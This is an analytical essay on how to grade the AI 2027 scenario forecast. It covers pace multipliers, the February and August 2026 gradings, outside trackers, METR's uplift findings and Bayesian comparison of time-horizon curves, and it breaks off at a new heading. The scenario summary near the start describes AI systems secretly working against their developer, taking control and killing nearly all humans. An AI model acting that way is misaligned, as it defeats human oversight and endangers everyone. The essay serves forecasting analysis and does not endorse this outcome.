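# Trajectory-fitting and prediction in scenario forecasts of AI progress

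## What a scenario forecast claims, and two ways to test it

A scenario forecast describes the future as one detailed, dated course of events, including what new systems can do, who builds them and how governments react. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that something will exist by a certain year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario forecast for artificial intelligence. It starts in mid-2025 and moves forward a few months at a time, then month by month from January 2027, until December 2027, when AI systems outdo the best humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024.

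Readers can check whether AI systems fully automate coding in early 2027, as they do in *AI 2027*, and whether the world is following the course the scenario describes. As of October 2026, the first question is still open, but the second has had several answers. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an early review by a reader, put the world about one month behind the story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

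An endpoint forecast is a claim about when the world will reach a named milestone, ideally with probabilities. A trajectory is the sequence of values or events that a scenario or model gives between its start and its end. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025 and 80% in early 2026. OpenAI's Operator agent had scored 38% on the test, and a skilled non-expert scores about 70%. A trajectory check compares events so far with a trajectory fixed beforehand. The result is often a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress relative to the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

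### Checking a trajectory and adjusting one

"Trajectory-fitting" can mean such a check, or it can mean adjusting the trajectory until it matches the results. The two differ greatly in their value as evidence. Suppose the best OSWorld score in the summer of 2025 falls short of the predicted 65%. Someone carrying out a trajectory check records a miss and may later work out how many months the 65% took to arrive. Post-hoc fitting means choosing or changing the trajectory, the data or the scoring after seeing the results, so that they match. Someone doing this might move the prediction to the autumn, switch to a benchmark on which the forecast did better, or decide that the chapter's main claim was that agents would be impressive but unreliable. With enough freedom of this kind, almost any scenario can be made to match almost any outcome, so a match is no evidence of the forecaster's foresight.

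A forecaster who learns something ought to revise the curve, and the revised curve may well be the better guide to 2028. But the forecaster can't count the data that prompted the revision as a success for the new curve.

### Time horizon, doubling time and uplift

Much of the argument over AI 2027 depends on the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the system runs. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains how time horizons are measured. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, collects coding tasks and measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each. AI systems succeed at the vast majority of tasks that take a person less than a minute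 and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures and finds the task length at which the success rate falls to 50% or 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, so it succeeded at about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person that long.

If the horizon grows from 15 minutes to 30 in four and a half months, and to an hour in another four and a half, its doubling time is four and a half months. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential and makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which the AI Futures Project, in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, calls "a great place for a forecast to start". In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland expects this kind of growth because he thinks AI systems should eventually beat humans at tasks of every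 length. Their time horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential curve can never reach.

The choice between the two kinds of growth matters a good deal over many doublings. Ten doublings increase 15 minutes to just over 250 hours, about a month and a half of human work. They take 45 months if each one takes four and a half months, but only about 29 months if the first takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

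Uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up a kind of work. In the scenario's early 2026, the leading company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants. That is an uplift of 1.5, so three months' worth of progress takes two months. Uplift depends on which kind of work is measured. By March 2027 in the scenario, the company runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirtyfold, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. AI progress as a whole is only about twice as fast, since Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past progress to more computing power, which extra coders do not supply.

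### The story and the models beside it

The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its agents, like those of other companies, are clumsy at errands but increasingly useful for code. During 2026 they begin to speed up AI research, China pools its best AI researchers and much of its computing power, and the job market for junior programmers falls into turmoil. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February Chinese spies steal the model. The superhuman coder, a system that does the coding work of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human, arrives in March, and a superhuman AI researcher follows in August. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on despite signs that its AI is working against it and reaches artificial superintelligence in December 2027, and by 2030 the AI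 systems control everything and kill nearly all humans. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, moves to a safer way of building AI and, with some luck, keeps control.

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking "what would happen next", and scrapped it and started over many times. They also published separate quantitative models. The one for coding, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Project's later forecasts use a somewhat weaker milestone, the automated coder. *Timelines Forecast* estimates the superhuman coder's arrival date in two ways.

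Their time-horizon-extension model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes and projects when the trend will reach the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central guess for that horizon was ten years of human work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the date when AI systems max out RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to cross each remaining gap to real work, such as handling very large codebases or working without ready-made tests. The forecasters also gave all-things-considered dates that allow for whatever the models leave out, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, added their own dates.

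| Arrival of the superhuman coder: median and 80% range, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

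The story only partly illustrates these models. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasts of computing power were made early and used directly in the scenario. The models of coding automation and of the speed of progress after it came later. They had some influence on the spacing of the milestones, but mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. An error in the timeline model therefore doesn't necessarily make the story wrong, and a year of events that fits the story doesn't directly confirm the model.

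### Why 2027

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is a mode. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the modal year as the single most likely year for a milestone to arrive, and the median arrival date as the point by which there is a 50% chance that it has arrived. The two tend to differ for new technologies because a milestone can arrive decades later than expected but only a little earlier. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still think the odds are about three to one that the milestone will arrive later.

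The authors were in roughly that position. When they began, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match human experts across intellectual work) was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, but nearly everyone on the team still regarded 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. Scott Alexander, who rewrote much of the text, explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten on launch day, that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland also said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Alexander suggested reading the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

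Newspapers later reported the whole difference between the old mode and the authors' new medians as a delay. The authors had moved their dates back by then, but part of the difference came from comparing a mode with medians.

The distinction also changes what each test can show. If March 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, the story's date is wrong, but this is only weak evidence against Lifland's endpoint forecast, which has a median of 2030. A pace multiplier below 1 is roughly what he should have expected from the start, because his median for the superhuman coder was about five years after publication, while in the story it arrives in just under two.

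### What "plausible" meant

Lifland told AXRP that the aim was to make the scenario as plausible as possible at its level of detail. The authors tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AI systems end up with goals of their own and how far the government steps in. But they also had to specify details they were less sure of, such as the AI's particular set of goals. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the set they chose. A check that counts every detail equally will therefore record many misses that the authors would have predicted.

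They also tried not to choose the likeliest event at every step. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the likelier outcome each month will always leave it out. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, though, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. With ten unrelated events of this sort, we should expect about ten extraordinary occurrences in total, so a story that includes none is very unlikely, even though each month's choice was the likelier one. Lifland thinks that AI 2027 probably still has too few surprises. But if it had more, critics could point to any one of them as absurd, and that particular one probably wouldn't happen.

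The same habit can distort dates. A project might have five steps, each of which takes three months with a probability of 50%, six months with 30% and a year with 20%. Adding up the most likely durations gives 15 months, but the average total is 28.5 months, and the chance that all five steps take only three months is about 3%. A scenario built this way gives dates that are too early even if its author has judged every step correctly. However, an unforeseen breakthrough may shorten the timeline.

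*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models by its own account, recommends using forecasts to structure planning rather than grading them on their dates. Defence planners similarly prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on its probability. This is a sensible way to use AI 2027, but it leaves open how much of the scenario to believe. The report also notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts that could be used to calibrate current ones. This shortage is a large part of the appeal of trajectory checks, which give forecasters something to score years before the scenario's endpoint.

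### Four possible outcomes

A scenario can do well on one test and badly on the other. For AI 2027 the combinations look like this:

| | Full coding automation arrives around March 2027 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Events through 2026 match the story** | The course holds all the way | Agents improve on schedule, but the step from very useful to fully autonomous takes years longer |
| **Events through 2026 do not match** | A late breakthrough makes up the lost time, or automation comes by a route the authors did not describe | Progress is off course early and the end does not come on time |

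The scenario could plausibly match early events and still get the ending wrong, because its two halves rest on different assumptions. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly describes better agents and bigger data centres, with much of this extrapolated from existing trends. From 2027, it depends on AI speeding up AI research, a feedback loop that has barely started at an uplift of 1.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues included an appendix on why their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026.

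In the reverse case, early events match the scenario poorly but the endpoint still arrives on time, which requires a sudden jump in progress. AI 2027 includes such a jump in March 2027, when OpenBrain lets its models think in a richer internal medium than written text and finds a more efficient way to train them on solutions they worked hard to reach. If a company made a discovery of that size in a world running well behind the scenario, it could still automate coding close to the forecast date.

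## How a scenario's trajectory is scored against events

The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in February 2026 and again in August, using the same method both times. The method is to write a detailed, concrete trajectory of the future, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on track or going in another direction. If they are on track, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario and makes the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

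The first step makes the others possible. Kokotajlo and colleagues found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague", so they gave dates and numbers for benchmark scores, revenues, company valuations and computing power. The third step is to judge whether the world is heading the same way as the scenario, and then how fast it is moving relative to the scenario. The direction has to be judged first because a ratio of speeds, or multiplier, only makes sense if the two match. If the leading companies had given up on agents in 2025 and used their data centres for drug design instead, no multiplier would have described the difference. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the qualitative claims one by one and calculated multipliers for the numerical ones.

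They treat the fourth step as a way of forecasting alongside their models. For example, the scenario places the progression from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that progression would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

### Working out a pace multiplier

SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI systems fix real software problems from open-source projects. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, and Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project reports that the best actual score was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

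The most obvious comparison is 74.5 divided by 85, or 88%, but this is misleading because AI systems could already score 72% at the start. The multiplier is about speed, so it has to compare times. The following formula is an illustration, not the project's own:

pace multiplier = time the scenario takes to reach the observed value ÷ time reality took to reach it

Suppose the scenario's score climbs in a straight line from 72% to 85%, a gain of 13 points over the whole period. The actual score rose 2.5 points in that time, to 74.5%. The scenario reaches that score after 2.5/13 of the period, so the multiplier is about 0.19, meaning that AI systems were improving on this benchmark at about a fifth of the predicted speed.

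By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, four points short of the target, but the multiplier had hardly changed. If mid-2025 means three months after publication, the straight line reaches 81% after about two months. The actual score took up to nine months to get there, so the multiplier is about 0.23. A forecast can be nearly right about the level but badly wrong about the speed, especially when it expects a large gain within a few months.

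OpenAI's valuation is a useful check on the formula. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario has the leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October. The increase took about six months instead of the predicted two to three, which gives a multiplier between 0.33 and 0.5. Lifland later gave the project's own figure for valuation as 44%, which is within that range.

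### The February 2026 grading

The February grading covered fifteen numerical predictions. Revenue did best, with OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace, except possibly for the size of the largest training run. The graders' best guess was that no company had run a substantially larger one than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were extremely unsure because companies disclose so little about training. Valuation, SWE-bench Verified and research uplift were all well behind. METR's 80% time horizon scored either 1.04 or 0.66, depending on whether the graders compared it with a corrected curve or the one they had originally published.

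The headline figure of roughly 65% depends on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category, such as compute, and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher mainly because seven of the fifteen predictions concern compute, where the scenario did well.

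As a hypothetical example, suppose the seven compute predictions average 1.0 and the other eight average 0.53. The mean of all fifteen is then 0.75. If the predictions are grouped into five categories, with compute averaging 1.0 and the other four averaging 0.53 each, the mean of the category averages is 0.62, though no prediction's score has changed.

The graders preferred the lower figure because they are mostly uncertain about what capabilities a given amount of compute will produce, and they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason, since a company can build data centres on schedule and still get disappointing models out of them. The choice also counted against the scenario, so it is unlikely to have been an attempt to flatter the forecast. Still, the result ranges from 58% to 84% depending only on which average is used, and a reader who sees only "65%" would not guess that.

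### Grading the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace. In the scenario, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that order food and fill in spreadsheets, but the agents struggle to win many users. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people adopted it. Coding agents did better, as in the scenario. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than $500 million in annualised revenue from its coding tool, Claude Code.

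Other sentences were partly right. In the scenario, coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams and make substantial changes on their own. Agents did work more independently, but the graders saw no especially large use of Slack or Teams. They decided that "the spirit of the prediction is correct". That is a fair reading, though a stricter grader could have marked the sentence half wrong. In the scenario, companies also update their models "frequently" instead of finishing them once and for all. The graders counted this as correct, citing more frequent releases. One reader replied that he had taken the sentence to mean retraining every day or every week, and would have graded it between a B- and a B.

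A grade can also depend on a footnote. *AI 2027* predicted that models in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote limits the claim to behaviour that users did not encourage. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of this behaviour but not all of it, and the graders called it a potential counterexample without resolving the question.

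Scoring is also difficult because OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, is fictional, so a grader has to choose a real company to compare it with. The scenario puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, a closer race than they had predicted. A commenter asked which company they thought was ahead, since different companies lead at different things. The same problem affects every numerical prediction about "the leading company". A grader who picks the company with the highest figure on each measure will get a faster pace than one who follows a single company throughout.

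Some passages describe what was already true when the scenario was published. The late-2025 chapter explains that developers first train a neural network to predict text, then train it to follow instructions, and write a document setting out how it should behave. The graders noted that all this was already the case in April 2025 and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". A story for general readers needs such passages to explain the present before it describes what changes. But they shouldn't count towards the scenario's record, because even someone who expected AI progress to stop the next day would have agreed with them. Including them can make a list of confirmed statements quite long.

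### The August 2026 regrading

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which metrics it used and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. The February and August gradings used different lists of items, so the considerably higher pace in August does not necessarily mean that progress sped up.

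The graders removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. In February they had compared a single uplift estimate with both of the scenario's figures, but this time they made separate estimates for the models companies had released and the models companies were using internally. They also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data.

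Retiring old predictions can change the average score even if nothing has changed in the world. The retired benchmark predictions included SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst results in the first grading, and removing a low score raises the average. If five categories average 62% and a grader drops one that scored 30%, the remaining four average 70%. Removing the late-2025 compute predictions probably lowered the average, because most of them had been on pace. Retiring old predictions can still be justified, since a missed target from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence of the speed of progress a year later.

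The February and August figures also aren't directly comparable, because August's 70% to 90% covers several ways of averaging, while February's 65% comes only from averaging by category. With every average included, February's range was 58% to 84%, so the bottom of the range rose by twelve points and the top by six.

Some of the rise came from real changes in items that stayed on the list. The scenario has the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026, and Lifland judged that spring that valuations had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to about on trend. Revenue had moved further ahead of its prediction.

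If the lists had been identical, a rise from 65% to 80%, the middle of the August range, would imply that progress between the two assessments ran at almost exactly the predicted speed. Both multipliers are averages since April 2025. At 65%, progress had covered about six months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025. At 80%, it had covered about 13 months of the scenario in 16 and a half. The difference is a little over seven scenario months in seven and a half months. Using 70% or 90% instead of 80% gives a speed of about 0.8 or 1.2 over that period. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a cumulative multiplier hides recent changes. If progress fell three months behind in 2025 and then matched the scenario's speed, the multiplier would still be below 1 for years.

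The worst result in August was for public salience, meaning how much attention people pay to AI. The survey the graders had chosen showed no increase, but they wondered whether it was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. Public salience matters for scoring *AI 2027* because the scenario also makes claims about politics, which depend heavily on whether voters are paying attention. If the only aim were to date the arrival of automated coding, the item could reasonably be dropped, because public attention doesn't make AI systems improve faster.

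The graders thought the scenario's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was very close to events and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. They saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the story. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was more accurate; by one benchmark index, the gap was around four months. In the story, OpenBrain has made itself secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached this standard, because neither company was yet secure against its own AI agents.

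### Assessments by outsiders

The earliest outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that essentially all the events due by August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The reviewer stressed that the delay was a matter of weeks. But the scenario was less than five months old in August, and a prediction that takes five months to come true instead of four has a multiplier of 0.8. By this measure, the review's result is much closer to the project's own gradings than "one month behind" suggests.

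Another reader, unconnected with the authors, has divided the scenario into 53 predictions and gives each a status. AI agents collect the evidence, and he approves every change. After about a year he had marked 14 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. He reported that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the nine untestable predictions, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. He considered his results broadly in line with a pace of 65%, but none of these percentages measures speed, so they can't confirm or contradict that figure.

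A count of this kind can still show patterns that an average hides. Most of the capability predictions in the tracker were behind the scenario's schedule, but several about security and government were ahead of it. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. The tracker matches this with an ability that the scenario gives to a model called Agent-2 about a year later, in early 2027. If the match is fair, a single multiplier is a poor summary, because events are ahead of some parts of the scenario and behind others.

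The sharpest outside criticism was about uplift. One reviewer argued that it was the most important part of the forecast, since everything that happens in 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, yet it had scored only 17% in February. In the reviewer's view, the respectable overall score came largely from benchmarks and data centres. Lifland replied that the 17% measures the pace of uplift's growth, not its level relative to the forecast. He and Kokotajlo explained that the score was so low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of where uplift stood at the start. When they wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project explained under its February post that it now believed uplift in late 2025 was about where it had once thought uplift was in early 2025.

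Suppose a forecaster estimates uplift at 1.13 in April and predicts 1.30 by December. She later concludes that it rose from 1.00 to 1.16 over that period. Measured from her original starting point, uplift gained 0.03 of the expected 0.17, so the multiplier is 0.18. Measured from the revised starting point, it gained 0.16, so the multiplier is 0.94. The second multiplier is close to 1 because her forecast had nearly the right slope, although its values were too high throughout.

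The authors suggested that their grade was therefore "arguably" too harsh. They have a point about the trend, but the reviewer's objection still applies in another form. If AI research needs a certain level of uplift before progress takes off, a line that is too low will reach that level late, even if its slope is correct. Nobody observes uplift directly, and Lifland called the project's figure an educated guess, so it is weak support for either a 17% or a 94%.

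### The scenario's figures for the end of 2026

In February the AI Futures Project listed the values it would watch during 2026. Most of them can now be compared with actual results.

*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, so the revenue figure is uncertain. If correct, it would put OpenAI above the scenario's year-end figure three months early. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, September 2026) gives a valuation that OpenAI was seeking, a price investors had not yet paid.

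| | *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | Newest value |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | About $70 billion (OpenAI, September 2026, unconfirmed) |
| Valuation of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion (OpenAI, September 2026, price sought) |
| Speed-up from AI | 1.9 times, for algorithmic progress | About 1.7 times, for overall progress (Anthropic, November 2026) |
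| 80% coding time horizon | About three work weeks | No reliable measurement at this length |

At constant percentage growth from $300 billion in April 2025 to the target of $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026, the valuation would pass $1.4 trillion in July 2026. Reaching $1.4 trillion in late September instead would make the multiplier about 0.85, even though that valuation is little more than half of the target. When a quantity grows this fast, a delay of two or three months opens a gap of hundreds of billions of dollars.

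The speed-up has changed most since August. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

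Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this with the scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They concluded that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

METR's 1.9 and the scenario's 1.9 measure different quantities. The scenario's figure is for algorithmic progress only. The scenario's authors assume that about half of all progress comes from compute, so making algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only about 1.45 times as fast. The figure to compare with 1.45 is 1.7, which is clearly higher.

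Nineteen months after publication, a lead of five months corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.26. The February grading put uplift at 0.17. Uplift may well have grown quickly since then, but part of this jump must come from a change of method. The graders used their own estimates of how much AI tools helped researchers in February, and the slope of benchmark scores at a single company in November. They also had not expected such an acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had given one of this kind a probability of about 4%.

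There are other reasons to treat the lead with caution. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, and Anthropic removed a good deal from the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues wrote their update in a hurry and said their modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

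Despite these doubts, METR's estimate is better evidence than the guesses behind the earlier uplift scores, because METR's researchers had access to internal data and interviewed staff. It also concerns the part of the scenario that drives everything after 2026. But it can't replace the August figure of 70% to 90%, which also covers revenue, valuation and public attention.

The time horizon is the hardest of the four to settle. The target of three work weeks is about 120 hours, but METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the year may end without a usable measurement. The target also depends on which model is used. A central trajectory from the April 2025 timelines model, chosen so that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, reaches about three work weeks by the end of 2026.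 When the AI Futures Project set its newer model to run at the speed of *AI 2027*, the horizon at the same date was about a year, roughly 17 times longer. An 80% horizon of two months would therefore be well ahead of the first trajectory but well behind the second.

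## What an early match shows about the end

Events that match a scenario support it only as far as rival forecasts predicted something else. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would build much larger data centres in 2025 and 2026, and they did. But a sceptic who thinks agents will stall in 2028 could have predicted the same construction, so the new data centres don't help us choose between the two forecasts.

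The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if A is true) ÷ P(evidence if B is true)

Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should end at three to one, or 75%. If forecasters A and B both gave an event a 90% chance, the ratio is 1, so the event favors neither, however well it matches their forecasts. If A gave it 20% and B gave it 2%, the event multiplies the odds in favor of A by ten, even though neither forecaster expected it.

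Suppose a reader in April 2025 gives 20% to the course of *AI 2027*, 30% to a world that looks identical until the end of 2026 but then takes another decade to automate coding, and 50% to a world in which agents stop improving in 2025. If 2026 ends as the scenario describes, she can rule out the third possibility, and the scenario rises from 20% to 40%. The early match is therefore evidence about the end. But the odds between the scenario and the slower world are still two to three, and no match before 2027 could have changed them, because the two are identical until then.

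### Two curves from one starting point

The timelines model by Lifland and Jurkovic lends itself to calculation because it contains two precise rivals. Both start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The exponential version keeps that doubling time, and the superexponential one shortens it by 10% with each doubling. (The graph that the authors published with the story shows neither curve.)

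Lifland and Jurkovic gave the superexponential rule in words. In June 2025 a blogger and computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned it into a formula. Call the first doubling time T0 and the reduction α, here 0.1. The second doubling takes T0(1 − α), the third T0(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up the first n doublings gives a geometric series:

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) ÷ α

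Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T0) ÷ ln(1 − α)

The horizon is the starting value H0 doubled n times, which simplifies to:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α = 0.1 the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T0/α, the bracket shrinks to zero and, because the exponent is negative, the formula's value goes to infinity. That happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. Past that point the formula stops giving meaningful values, and when titotal entered a date in 2030, the result was a complex number. This alone doesn't refute the curve, since it could be a fair approximation until the superhuman coder arrives, when the model stops using it.

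| Months after the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Gap, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95 minutes | 115 minutes | 0.3 |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours | 1.9 |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours | 7.3 |

If measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of half a doubling, a reading exactly on the faster curve favors that curve by a likelihood ratio of exp(d²/2σ²), where d is the number of doublings between the two curves. At 12 months the ratio is about 1.2. Lifland gave the two kinds of growth equal weight, so a perfect match after a year should have raised his probability of the faster kind from 50% to about 54%. The ratio is still only about 4 at 18 months, but it is over 1,000 at 24 months.

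The strong evidence therefore arrives late. On the faster curve, the horizon takes 29 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder, which is a month and a half of human work. Someone waiting for a decisive reading at 24 months would get it about five months before that threshold.

### What the calculation leaves out

A standard deviation of half a doubling is optimistic. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a LessWrong post, gives METR's 95% confidence interval for the Anthropic model's time horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans about three and a half doublings, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings. With errors of that size, the ratio at 24 months falls from over 1,000 to about 10, and the ratio at 12 months is barely above 1.

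More readings would help if their errors were independent. Ten independent readings on the faster curve at 12 months would together give a ratio of nearly 5 if the standard deviation were half a doubling, but only about 1.6 if it were 0.9 of a doubling. However, METR tests successive models on many of the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI systems unusually well, every reading will be too high, and ten readings may provide little more evidence than one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports "substantial overlap" even between its old and new task suites.

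The worked example also ignores the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. The full model applies this speed-up to both curves, so its "exponential" version also grows faster than exponentially. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself guessed that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The discrepancy came from a bug that, halfway to the superhuman coder, multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 3.1 instead of the roughly 1.9 Lifland had intended. Correcting this alone delayed the median arrival by nine months.

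Assumptions about how AI automates AI research can affect the end date more than anything in METR's data. When the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved by roughly three to five years, and *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the change mainly to better modelling of this automation. Two forecasters can agree on every time horizon measured so far and still differ by years on the end date.

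The most serious simplification is treating the parameters of both curves as known. A steady exponential with a doubling time of 4.1 months passes through 115 minutes at 12 months, and one with a doubling time of 3.3 months passes through 38 hours at 24 months. Lifland and Jurkovic considered both values quite possible, since their 80% range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. The ratio of over 1,000 is therefore evidence against one particular exponential curve, not against exponential growth in general.

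Suppose each kind of growth can have any doubling time in that range, spread lognormally as in the original model, and the reading at 24 months is again 38 hours. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.9, which very slightly favours the steady exponential. Because the doubling time is unknown, the superexponential curve could have reached almost any value by then, from a few hours to infinity, so each particular value had little probability.

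The shape of the curve remains to be tested. The horizon doubles equally often in the first and second years on a steady exponential, but 2.9 times in the first and 4.3 times in the second on the original superexponential curve. If the doubling time is completely free and each reading is off by half a doubling, two readings that show exactly this superexponential pattern favor it by a likelihood ratio of only about 2. By the third year the bend would be unmistakable, but by then the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder by Jurkovic's standard.

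### Rival curves through the same data

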